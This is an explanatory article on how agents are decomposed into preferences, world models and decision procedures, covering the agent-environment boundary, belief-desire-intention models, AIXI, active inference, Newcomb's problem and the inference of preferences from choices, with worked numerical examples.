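# The parts of an agent and its boundary with the environment

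## What are the parts of an agent?

An agent is a system that chooses its actions based on their expected results. People, animals, companies, chess programs and delivery robots all count as agents in one field or another. An agent is usually described as having three parts: preferences about how things turn out, a world model that predicts what its actions would lead to, and a decision procedure that uses both to choose an action. For example, a driver who wants to get home early takes the tunnel because they expect a jam on the bridge. The wish to get home early is a preference, the expected jam is a prediction of the world model, and the decision procedure uses both to choose the tunnel.

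Decision theory, the study of how choices follow (or should follow) from beliefs and desires, starts from this description, and so do most textbooks of artificial intelligence. The description may be literal, with parts that an engineer could find by opening the system up, or it may only be a handy summary of what the system does.

### The agent-environment loop

The environment is everything the agent interacts with that does not count as part of the agent. The two affect each other in a cycle. For example, a courier robot delivering a parcel receives an observation, such as a radio report about traffic. It uses the report to replace or adjust what its memory held about that road, then acts by turning left. The environment then changes, with the robot on a different street and other vehicles in new positions, and the robot receives a new observation.

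*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes this cycle as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard formalism for it. At time t, the environment is in state s_t. The agent receives an observation o_t, which depends on the state but may reveal only part of it. The agent then takes an action a_t, and the probability of each possible next state depends on s_t and a_t. Since the agent never sees the state itself, it has to rely on its history, the sequence of observations and actions so far. A policy maps that history and the task to an action, or to a probability for each action. The definition doesn't specify how the agent computes this mapping.

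A physical system can use only the parts of its history that it has stored. Poole and Mackworth, in the textbook section *Agents and Environments*, therefore build the policy out of two functions. One takes the agent's present memory and the new observation and returns the updated memory. The other takes the same inputs and returns a command. They call the memory a "belief state", a term that covers anything the agent has retained. Their example is a program that buys toilet paper partly according to how the price compares with the average of the last 20 days. One version stores all 20 prices. A simpler version stores only a running estimate of the average and updates it every day. The estimate gives more weight to recent prices, but it is much easier to maintain.

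### Preferences, world model and decision procedure

An agent's preferences are its ranking of outcomes. If the ranking compares every pair of outcomes and has no cycles, a utility function can represent it by giving higher numbers to preferred outcomes. If the function represents only a ranking, only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 represent the same preferences.

An agent choosing under uncertainty needs more than an order of preference, because it must weigh a small chance of something very good against a large chance of something fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the standard way to measure how strong preferences are, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok second and Amsterdam least. She is offered either Bangkok for certain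 or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are varied until she doesn't mind which she gets. If that happens at a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok is at 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, but the relative distances are meaningful.

The world model is whatever in the agent predicts how the environment behaves, including how it responds to the agent's actions. Russell and Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, distinguish knowledge of how the world changes by itself (an overtaking car will be closer in a moment) from knowledge of what the agent's own actions do (turning the wheel clockwise takes the car to the right). Zhu uses the term more broadly, for any learned representation of an environment that supports understanding, prediction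 or decision-making. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on the definition, but adds that a useful model must predict how the environment changes under intervention, as well as which observations occur together. An agent that had learned only that open umbrellas and wet streets occur together might open an umbrella to wet the street.

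The decision procedure is the rule or computation that selects an action, given preferences and a world model. The best-known rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. For each available action a, compute

EU(a) = Σ_s P(s) U(a,s)

and take the action for which the sum is largest. Here s runs over the states the world might be in, P(s) is the probability the agent gives to state s, and U(a,s) is the utility of taking action a when s is the case. In this simple form the rule assumes that the agent's choice has no influence on which state obtains.

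The formula mostly separates beliefs, in P, from preferences, in U. But U(a,s) combines what would happen, which belongs to the world model, with how good that would be, which depends on preferences. *Decision Theory*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, makes this clearer by writing the second term as u(A(S)), where A(S) is the consequence of doing A in state S and u is the utility of that consequence.

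### The courier's choice

The courier robot can take a short road or a long one. The short road is worth 10 if it is clear and 0 if it is blocked. The long road is always clear and is worth 6. The robot assigns a probability of 0.3 to a blockage, so the short road has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, compared with 6 for the long road. A robot that maximises expected utility therefore takes the short road.

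Now change one part at a time, starting again from the original robot each time.

| Change | Short road | Long road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 | 6 | Short |
| Belief: chance of blockage is 0.5 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | 6 | Long |
| Preferences: a blocked road is worth −10 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4 | 6 | Long |
| Procedure: choose the best worst case | Worst case 0 | Worst case 6 | Long |

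The rule in the last row, which decision theorists call maximin, doesn't use probabilities. It picks the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

The change of preferences doesn't alter how the robot ranks the outcomes. The clear short road is still first, the long road second and the blocked road last, but the blocked road is now further below the other two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has a similar case, in which someone decides whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If the utilities are 10 for staying dry with free hands, 5 for staying dry with an umbrella to carry and 0 for getting wet, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 to 4. If they are 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. Lowering the utility of the blocked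 road from 0 to −10 is a change of preferences only if the consequence itself stays the same, for example a late parcel that now counts for more. If the robot had instead learned that a blocked road would trap it overnight, the same −10 would reflect a change in its world model.

The parts are therefore distinct in the sense that an engineer could alter any one of them without changing the others. Someone watching at the junction couldn't tell from a single choice which part had changed, because all three altered robots take the long road. Further choices would help. If the long road were worth only 4.5, the robot with the altered belief would switch back to the short road (5 against 4.5), while the other two would still take the long one. At 3, the robot with the altered preferences would switch back too. But this method works because there are only a few possible changes and the numbers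 are known, and an observer of a real agent starts with neither advantage.

### Behaviour and structure

Russell and Norvig distinguish between a system's behaviour, meaning what it does across situations, and its structure, meaning how it is organised inside. The agent function is the complete mapping from everything the agent might have perceived to what it then does. The agent program runs inside the agent and produces that mapping. An experimenter could in principle write out the function by trying every possible sequence of inputs, without looking at the program.

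Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. It perceives which square it is in and whether that square is dirty, so it has four possible perceptions at each step. One program for it has three lines: if the square is dirty, suck; otherwise, if in A, go right; otherwise, go left. Another program stores a table with an entry for every possible sequence of perceptions and looks up the action. For a lifetime of ten steps, the table has 1,398,100 entries. Both programs produce the same behavior, so an observer who saw only the cleaner could not tell which one it was running.

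The courier robot could also do without utilities and sums. With the original utilities, the short road has the higher expected utility exactly when the chance of a blockage is below 0.4, so the robot could follow a single rule that it takes the short road if the reported chance is below 0.4 and the long road otherwise. As long as the roads keep their values, it drives just like a robot that calculates. If the long road gets slower, and the rule's author did not provide for that, the calculating robot needs one new number, while somebody has to work out a new threshold for the other. Russell and Norvig make this argument for systems that represent their goals and knowledge explicitly. When it starts to rain, such a system can revise what it knows about its brakes, and all the relevant behaviour adjusts, whereas a system of fixed rules would need many of them rewritten.

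Size also limits which structures can produce a given behaviour. Russell and Norvig calculate that a lookup table for chess would need at least 10^150 entries, and the observable universe contains fewer than 10^80 atoms, so no real chess player could work from such a table. This rules out only one structure for one complex behaviour, and many others remain possible.

This distinction also applies to the expected-utility rule, which describes a computation inside the agent if it is read as a decision procedure. Many decision theorists do not read it that way. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry, the rule is a standard for assessing choices, and a rational agent need only act as if it were maximising expected utility. The three-line vacuum cleaner meets that standard under a suitable measure of success, though it contains no utility function. The distinction applies to preferences too.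 Some economists treat them as nothing more than patterns of choice, so that they only summarise behaviour. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treat them as judgements that explain the choices, and those judgements have to be somewhere in the agent.

### The missing boundary

An agent's preferences, world model and decision procedure are all on its side of the loop, but the three-part description does not specify where that side ends. The loop needs a boundary because observations are whatever crosses it into the agent, and actions are whatever crosses it out. The expected-utility formula also needs a boundary, between actions, which the agent directly controls, and states, which affect the result but are beyond its control. Suppose the courier robot's motor sometimes overheats on hills. The motor is ordinarily considered part of the robot, but the robot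 cannot choose whether it overheats, so in the formula, overheating is part of the state, along with the roadworks and the weather.

Poole and Mackworth handle this by dividing an agent into a body, with its sensors and motors, and a controller that receives signals from the body and sends commands to it. The controller treats the body and the environment as one thing. We can therefore draw the line around the courier in at least two places. Its action is a movement along the road if we draw the line at the casing, but an electrical command if we draw it at the controller, which makes the wheels part of the outside world. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that the choice has mathematical consequences in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards. Engineers can count a step that pre-processes the observations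 as part of the agent or as part of the environment. Value functions, which measure how much reward to expect from a given situation, depend on that choice even though the problem is the same.

Some researchers therefore count the boundary as one of the agent's parts. The research group Dovetail lists it first on its page *Agent*, followed by the input and output channels, and says that it may be fuzzy. A physical agent's boundary can hardly be perfectly sharp, because the agent is made of the same stuff as its surroundings. For example, a collision can damage the courier's memory as well as its paintwork.

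### The thermostat

The standard borderline case is a thermostat. It senses the temperature of a room, and its simple policy is to switch the heater on when the temperature falls below a set point and off when the room is warm enough. Switching the heater changes what the thermostat senses next, so it completes the whole loop from sensing to acting and back.

The three parts are harder to find in a thermostat. The set point looks like a preference, and Poole and Mackworth accept it as one in *Agents Situated in Environments*. They say the preference for a pleasant room is embedded in the device, even if the thermostat arguably does not know it has this preference. Comparing the temperature with the set point can pass for a decision procedure. But an ordinary thermostat has no world model, since nothing in it predicts that the heater will warm the room. The designer knew that it would and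 wired the switch accordingly. If agents select their actions in light of expected results, whether a thermostat is an agent depends largely on whether the designer's expectation counts.

Definitions of an agent differ on whether a thermostat qualifies. Franklin and Graesser, in *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?*, define an autonomous agent as a system within an environment that senses that environment and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and so as to affect what it senses later. A thermostat meets this definition, which they accept as an oddity of extreme cases. A payroll program does not, because its output normally has no effect on its later input. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, require more of an agent. It must build a world model, use it to compare the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably carry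 out the best one. They consider a thermostat agent-like only in a broad and metaphorical sense. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also places the thermostat below its minimum for an agent, because all it does with its set point is compare the current temperature against it.

Russell and Norvig treat "agent" as a tool for analysing systems, not as a category that divides the world into agents and non-agents. They remark that one could call a pocket calculator an agent that chooses to display 4 when given "2 + 2 =", but that doing so hardly helps anyone understand calculators. This approach is sensible for an engineer but less useful to someone who wants to know whether an unfamiliar system has goals that it would keep pursuing in new circumstances, because that depends on the system and not on what is convenient to call it.

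The disagreement over the thermostat reflects three wider disputes. The first is about which parts an agent must have, and whether it must really contain them or only behave as though it did. The second is about where the agent's boundary lies, and whether that question has a correct answer. The third is about how agents relate to optimisation processes, which reliably bring a system into a small set of target states from many starting points. A thermostat does this for the temperature of a room. A bowl also does it for a marble dropped anywhere inside it, although hardly anyone thinks a bowl is an agent.

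## Which decompositions have been proposed, and how do they differ?

The simplest decomposition has two parts, beliefs and desires. Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Leonard Savage in 1954 gave it a mathematical form, in which beliefs are probabilities, desires are utilities and the expected-utility rule combines them.

Ramsey first treated a degree of belief as a fact about a person's psychology, but in a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he treated probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. Savage's representation theorem, which derives both probabilities and utilities from choices, fits the later view better.

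Neither view explains where an agent's options come from. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) points out that decision theorists take the options as given, whereas a real agent has to work out what it could do. Finding and comparing options takes time, and the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine its starting assumptions.

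### Intentions as a third part

The belief-desire-intention model adds intentions to deal with this. Its philosophical basis is Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), which argues that intentions are states of mind in their own right, not combinations of beliefs and desires. People sometimes settle on one of several options that their beliefs and desires rank as equal. For example, someone who could buy a book equally well at either of two shops picks one, and then thinks only about how to get there. Intentions also have to meet a stricter standard of consistency than desires. Bratman can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today while knowing that he can't do both, but it would be irrational for him to intend to do both.

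Bratman and colleagues turned this into a design for an artificial agent. The agent stores beliefs, desires and intentions, and organises its intentions into plans that may be incomplete. One process proposes ways to fill the gaps in a plan, and another proposes options when the surroundings change. A filter then removes options that conflict with existing plans, and the agent weighs only the rest. If the courier robot plans to deliver a parcel by noon, the filter removes a detour that lasts until one o'clock, so the robot spends no time considering it. An override lets some conflicting options through, for example when the battery is nearly empty. If the override is too sensitive, the plans no longer save the robot any deliberation, and if it is not sensitive enough, the robot misses real emergencies.

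Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, give an engineering argument for including intentions among an agent's parts. Their example is a system for managing air traffic at Sydney airport, where the wind can change while the system is calculating a landing sequence or while aircraft are carrying one out. Decision theory requires the system to decide again after every change, which may take so long that the answer is out of date. An ordinary program runs to the end regardless of any change. The system needed something in between, so it had to store its current course of action, which they call its intentions.

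They also derive the three parts from an ordinary decision tree. They split the tree into possible worlds, one for each way the chance events could turn out. The probabilities of the worlds give the agent's beliefs, the payoffs on the paths give its desires, and the paths the decision rule selects give its intentions. On this account, an intention is the saved output of a decision, but it still affects behaviour because agents can differ in how firmly they hold to it. A "blindly committed" agent refuses any change of belief or desire that conflicts with its intention. A "single-minded" agent drops the intention because of a new belief, and an "open-minded" one also drops it because of a new desire.

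Some philosophers deny that intentions are a separate part of an agent. Sinhababu, in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, argues that an intention is a desire paired with a belief. He addresses Bratman's list of what intentions do: they control conduct, resist reconsideration and feed into further reasoning. Roy (2005), in *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?*, suggests a compromise in which an ideal agent needs no separate intentions because its strategy, a complete plan for every situation, already fills their role. For an agent with limited powers of thought, setting up the decision problem is as important as solving it, and plans help to set it up. This seems right, and it means that which parts an agent has depends partly on how much computing it can do.

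### Model, reward and search in one formula

AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, goes to the other extreme and puts no limit on computing. The agent begins with no knowledge of its particular environment. In each cycle k, up to a last cycle m, it takes an action a_k and then receives an observation o_k and a numerical reward r_k. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice in one line:

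a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_{q: U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from right to left, starting with the last sum, which is the world model. Each q is a computer program that might be the environment, and U, here a universal computer and not a utility function, runs q on the agent's actions. The sum includes only programs whose output matches the observations and rewards. A program of ℓ(q) bits has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves its weight and simpler environments count for more. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes this sum as an extension of Solomonoff's prior, a universal method of predicting sequences, to an agent that also acts.

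The square brackets contain the total future reward, the only quantity the agent tries to increase. Everything to their left is search. The agent takes a maximum over its own choices and a weighted average over the environment's responses, alternating between them in the order they will happen.

Suppose one cycle is left and only two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Their weights are 1/1024 and 1/4096, a ratio of 4 to 1. The shorter program gives a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right. The longer one gives 0 for left and 5 for right. Weighted by that ratio, left scores 4 × 1 = 4 and right scores 1 × 5 = 5, so AIXI goes right. If an earlier observation had ruled out the longer program, AIXI would have gone left.

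The formula seems to separate the three parts perfectly, but the only preference it contains is for more reward. The 1 and the 5 in the example came from the programs, so they belong to the world model. AIXI has to learn what brings reward in the same way as everything else. Dovetail's *Ideal agent* describes the reward as a hard-coded part of the observation stream.

No computer can run AIXI. Its actions are "limit-computable", which means that a computer could approach the right answer but could never confirm that it had reached it. Researchers have built approximations, and Hutter describes one that learned Pacman and noughts and crosses without being given the rules. It replaced the sum over all programs with a method from data compression, and the full search with one that samples possible futures. AIXI remains a theoretical benchmark, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses it as the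 upper bound on a formal measure of intelligence.

### Preferences as predictions

Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed to describe living things, also removes the reward. The agent has a generative model, which assigns probabilities to observations and to the hidden states behind them, and prior beliefs about which observations it will receive, which serve as its preferences. *What is value* shows how such beliefs can replace the cost functions of ordinary control theory. According to *The anatomy of choice*, a sense of agency rests on prior beliefs about one's own future behavior, including the belief that one will end up in one's characteristic states. On this view, a person who keeps warm expects to be warm and acts to make the expectation come true.

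In the notation of *Active inference* (2019), log P(o) takes the place of the reward for an observation o. The agent chooses the action with the lowest expected free energy. If it will be able to see the outcome without any ambiguity, this quantity reduces to

G(a) = Σ_o Q(o|a) log [Q(o|a) / P(o)]

where Q(o|a) is the probability of observing o after action a. G(a) measures how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones, and it is zero when they match exactly.

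Minimising G can lead to a different choice from maximising expected utility. Suppose the courier robot's prior gives a probability of 0.9 to arriving on time and 0.1 to arriving late. One road always gets it there on time, and another does nine times out of ten. With natural logarithms, G is about 0.11 for the reliable road and 0 for the unreliable one, so the robot takes the unreliable road. An agent that maximised expected utility, with log P(o) as the utility, would take the reliable one. If the prior for arriving on time were 0.999, both would take the reliable road. The choice therefore depends on the size of the probabilities in the prior, whereas with an ordinary utility only the relative distances between values matter.

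Researchers disagree about whether active inference removes the line between beliefs and preferences. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) describes it as making the symmetry between the two part of what defines an agent. In *On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge and colleagues (2020) see the merger as a drawback, because it biases the agent's model of what is likely to happen towards what the agent prefers. They contrast this with control as inference, a related framework that keeps an accurate model and adds the goals as a separate variable. *Active Inference* (2026) holds that active inference preserves the classical distinction, since beliefs encode what the agent takes to be the case and preferences encode what it wants.

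The two sides are partly talking about different things. An engineer can usually find P(o) in the program and change it without touching the rest, so in that sense the preferences are still a separate part. But they are the same kind of object as beliefs, and only their role in the calculation makes them preferences. In the merged model alone, a probability of 0.9 for arriving on time could mean that the robot expects to be punctual or that it wants to be. The distinction is even less clear if the agent learns its priors from experience, as the framework allows, because a robot that was often late might come to prefer being late.

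### Lists with other purposes

Dovetail lists five parts: a boundary, input and output channels, a world model, a representation of values, and a mechanism that chooses actions. Its page *Agent* argues for them by considering a system that would reliably improve the state of the world, by its own standard, in any of a wide range of environments. Such a system needs a way to affect its environment. It also needs information, because a series of turns that delivers a parcel in one city would lead to the wrong place in another. The page concludes that the system must have some kind of model to work out which environment it is in and choose accordingly. The argument shows that the system's actions have to depend on what it observes, but not that the model must be a distinct component. The page itself allows that the model may be mixed up with the planning.

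Dovetail intends the list as a description of structure. It uses "utility maximiser" to mean an algorithm that maximises utility by construction, not just any system whose choices happen to fit a utility function. It is so far a conjecture that the right behaviour implies this structure. Another of its pages, *Values*, explains why the parts can't be fully independent. An agent can only value things that its world model represents. Suppose the courier robot values getting parcels to "the depot", and a better map then shows three separate buildings where the depot used to be. The old preference no longer determines which building counts. Researchers call this an ontological crisis. The engineer in the courier example could change the robot's beliefs without changing its preferences because both kept using the same concepts.

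Dovetail lists an agent's components, whereas Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, list its capacities: affordances (the actions open to it), goal-directedness and intelligence, each of which it has to some degree. They define goal-directedness as preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. A classifier that only learns to predict how likely each label is has no goal in this sense, but it would have one if it artificially gave one label twice as much weight. Intelligence covers knowledge, memory and reasoning, so it includes the world model and much of the decision procedure.

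They group the parts this way because someone trying to make a system safe can restrict each of these capacities. A division into world model and decision procedure would be less useful for that. They argue that an AI system needs all three capacities to be dangerous in the ways that worry them, so removing one should prevent most kinds of loss of control. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would have a world model and answer questions from it, with no goals and very few affordances.

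In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) writes for people who build software agents. He defines an agent by its goal specification G, policy generator Π, memory M and environment interface E. The policy generator uses the goals, observations and memory to work out a course of action while the system is running. This requirement excludes a robot that follows a fixed path, because somebody specified its actions in advance. It also excludes Kubernetes operators, which are programs that keep a computer cluster in a chosen state by applying fixed corrections. By the same reasoning it would exclude a thermostat. A language model without memory does not meet the definition either, because it pursues no goal from one interaction to the next.

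Foster's four parts do not include a world model. A classical planning program has an explicit description, written by engineers, of what each action does. The agents he has in mind often have only an incomplete description, or one implicit in a neural network, and they have to find out what a tool will do as they go along. He also leaves out authority, meaning what the agent has permission to do, although he considers it essential in practice. An agent may be able to delete a database without being allowed to. Authority belongs to the relationship between the agent and whoever it acts for, so it can't be one of the agent's internal parts.

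These lists may differ because researchers want to predict and control different things. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, argues this using the example of a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest route through a maze. A control theorist can model it with set points and feedback, without including any memory beyond its present state. Many cognitive scientists would refuse to call it an agent because it has no working memory and no representation of a goal. Hallgren treats the parts as modelling choices, justified by how well they predict. This explains much of the variety, but some disagreements are about facts. For example, an engineer can check whether Rao and Georgeff's system stores its current plan.

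### Does the decision procedure need a place of its own?

Most of these proposals treat the decision procedure as the simple part, in which the agent picks the best option given its beliefs and preferences. Newcomb's problem shows that "best" can be ambiguous even when the beliefs and preferences are fixed. William Newcomb invented the problem, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor forecast what the agent would do. The predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. If it forecast that the agent would take only the opaque box, it put the $1,000,000 inside. Otherwise it left the box empty.

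Evidential decision theory tells the agent to use the probability of each state given the act. Its choice is itself evidence of what the predictor did, so the calculation is:

- Opaque box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

It therefore takes only the opaque box. With these prizes, it would do so whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 50.05%.

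Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its act can cause. The million is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and the agent can't change that. If p is the probability that the million is there, taking the opaque box alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so the agent takes both.

The two agents can agree about the predictor's accuracy, when it filled the box and how much money is worth, yet still choose differently. This seems to prove that the decision procedure is a separate part, since nothing else is left to explain the difference.

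A defender of the two-part view can reply that the agents do have different beliefs, namely about what depends on the act. We can write a single rule for both:

EU(a) = Σ_s P_a(s) U(a,s)

Here P_a(s) is the probability the agent assigns to state s, supposing it does a. For the evidential agent, the probability that the box is full is 0.99 if it takes one box and 0.01 if it takes both. For the causal agent, the probability is p either way. Both agents now follow the same procedure and differ only in their world models.

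*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* compares an agent that chooses single actions with one that chooses a policy, or a whole rule for acting, where both care about the same outcomes. If their world models include only causal effects, the two agents behave identically. They can behave differently if the models also include non-causal links, such as the link between how an agent chooses and an earlier prediction of its choice. The second agent then resembles one that follows updateless decision theory, which also selects policies.

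The line between model and procedure is therefore partly a matter of convention. But the evidential agent doesn't think that its choice will make money appear in the box, so "depends on" has to cover mere correlation if we are to describe its beliefs this way. We also can't move every feature of a procedure into the model. The maximin rule, for example, chooses the action with the best worst case. We could describe an agent that follows it as maximising expected utility while being certain that each action will turn out as badly as possible. But if we changed the prizes so that a different state became the worst one, those "beliefs" would have to change without any new evidence about the world, which beliefs shouldn't do. The evidential agent's probabilities don't have this problem, because they stay the same whatever the boxes are worth.

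Limits on computing strengthen the case for treating the procedure as a separate part of the agent. Two chess programs can use the same rules and score positions the same way, yet play different moves because one looks three moves ahead and the other looks ten. An engineer who wanted to improve the weaker program would have to look at its search, even though we could describe the difference as one in the programs' beliefs about which moves lead to a win.

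| Proposal | Parts | What selects the action | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramsey and Savage | Probabilities, utilities | Expected-utility rule | Where options come from; the cost of thinking |
| Belief-desire-intention | Beliefs, desires, intentions | Deliberation within existing plans | One fixed rule for when to reconsider |
| AIXI | Weighted programs, reward, search | Full search to the last cycle | Limits on computing |
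| Active inference | Generative model, including preferred observations | Lowest expected free energy | Preferences as a separate kind of state |
| Dovetail | Boundary, channels, world model, values, selection mechanism | The selection mechanism | How the agent learns its model |
| Bengio and colleagues | Affordances, goal-directedness, intelligence | No single part | How the three combine into a choice |
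| Foster | Goals, policy generator, memory, environment interface | The policy generator | A separate world model; authority |

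## Can preferences and beliefs be recovered from behaviour?

Economists usually can't observe people's preferences and beliefs directly, so they infer them from choices. They justify this with representation theorems, which start from axioms about choices, for example that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The theorems show that any agent whose choices obey all the axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, for some assignment of probabilities and utilities.

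Savage's theorem is the best-known example of recovering preferences and beliefs from choices. Savage treated an act as a list of consequences, one for each state the world might be in. Suppose a market trader can have either £10 if it rains tomorrow or £10 if it stays dry. If she takes the bet on rain, then by Savage's definition rain is more probable for her than dry weather. Comparing many such bets on finer and finer events gives her probabilities numerical values, and her choices between gambles then give her utilities. According to *Context-dependent Utilities*, preferences that satisfy Savage's postulates determine a unique probability for every event and a utility function that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

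### What a prize is worth in different states

Inferring the trader's beliefs from her bet assumes that £10 is worth as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one. That may be false, because rain keeps her customers away and she may need the money more when it rains.

Suppose she doesn't mind which of the two bets she gets. One explanation is that she gives rain a probability of 0.5 and values a pound at 1 in any weather. Another is that she gives rain a probability of only 0.25, but a pound is worth 2 to her if it rains and 2/3 if it stays dry. The two explanations agree on every bet that anyone could offer her:

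| Bet | Rain 0.5, dry 0.5; a pound is worth 1 | Rain 0.25, dry 0.75; a pound is worth 2 or 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| £6 if it rains, £2 if dry | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 | 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 4/3 = 4 |
| £3 in any weather | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 3 | 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3 |
| Nothing if it rains, £10 if dry | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 20/3 = 5 |

The probability of rain has halved and the value of money in the rain has doubled, so their product is the same as before. The same trick works for any probabilities P′ that give zero to the same states as P. The observer only has to set

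U′(s,x) = U(x) × P(s) / P′(s)

so that P′(s)U′(s,x) equals P(s)U(x) in every state. In the courier example, further choices could separate a change of belief from a change of preference because the observer knew the utilities. Further bets are useless here. So is watching how the trader's bets change after a weather forecast, because the forecast shifts both sets of probabilities in the same proportions.

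Savage's postulates don't rule out the second explanation. One of them requires the ranking of two prizes to stay the same whichever event occurs, and the trader satisfies it under both explanations by preferring more money to less in any weather. The postulate restricts the order of the prizes, not how much more the trader values one than the other. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* therefore holds that the assumption that a prize has the same value in every event has no behavioural content. Infinitely many sets of probabilities fit the same preferences, and nobody can test whether the set that Savage's theorem picks out represents the agent's real beliefs.

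Using money as the prize doesn't guarantee that the prize has the same value in every state. Suppose a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 200 yen, and an investor doesn't mind whether she wins $1 in the first case or $1 in the second. If dollars have a constant value, she thinks the two cases are equally likely. She also doesn't mind whether she wins 100 yen in the first case or 200 yen in the second, since each is worth a dollar. If yen have a constant value, she gives the first case a probability of 2/3. Dollars and yen can't both have a constant value, and we can't tell from her choices which one does.

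One proposed remedy is to ask the agent to rank imaginary gambles in which a lottery decides both the state and the prize. The observer knows the lottery's probabilities, so the rankings show how much a prize is worth to the agent in each state. But nobody can offer the trader a gamble that determines the weather, so this method relies on her opinions about imaginary cases.

The trader's bets are the same under both explanations, but the accuracy of her beliefs depends on which one is true. If it rains on a quarter of all days, she is well informed under the second explanation and badly mistaken under the first.

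### Jeffrey and Bolker's theory

Savage's theory also needs acts that nobody could perform. In his example, a cook with five eggs in a bowl decides whether to add a sixth, which may be rotten. Savage's proof requires an act that produces a six-egg omelette in every state, including the one where the sixth egg is rotten. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided such acts by having the agent rank propositions, such as "it rains" or "I break the egg into the bowl", by how welcome the news would be. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory.

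This theorem gives a weaker kind of uniqueness than Savage's. Suppose the trader gives rain and dry weather a probability of 0.5 each and desirabilities of −1 and 1, so that having no news about the weather comes out at 0. An observer could equally well assign probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 and desirabilities of −2 and 2/3. The average is still 0, with dry weather above it and rain below. If D is the desirability and the scale has its zero at "no news", the same preferences are compatible with any pair of the form

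P′(A) = P(A) × (1 + cD(A)) and D′(A) = D(A) / (1 + cD(A))

as long as 1 + cD(A) is positive for every proposition A. In the example, c is 0.5.

This leaves much less undetermined than state-dependent utility does, because the single number c determines all the changes. Propositions the agent likes equally keep their relative probabilities. If there is no limit to how good or how bad things can be for the agent, only c = 0 meets the condition, and the probabilities are unique. But if there are limits, the agent's preferences may not settle whether it considers rain as likely as dry weather.

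### When the decision procedure is also unknown

All of this assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. People make mistakes, so an observer has to work out how they choose as well as what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this problem by dividing a person into a reward function and a planner. The reward function R scores each action in each state. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and exactly how the environment works, so further observation would teach the observer nothing.

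Consider a man who sets his alarm for six every evening, then switches it off and sleeps until eight. Several pairs of planner and reward lead to the same mornings:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rational: picks the best action | Sleeping late is good |
| Anti-rational: picks the worst action | Sleeping late is bad |
| Indifferent: sleeps late whatever the reward | Zero for everything |
| Biased towards immediate comfort | Getting up at six is good |

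The man's policy is no evidence for the last row over the others, though most people would probably choose that row, especially if he complained about his mornings. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward function, some planner turns it into the observed policy. So whatever an assistant did to try to help him, there would be a reward function compatible with the evidence for which its regret was at least half of the worst possible.

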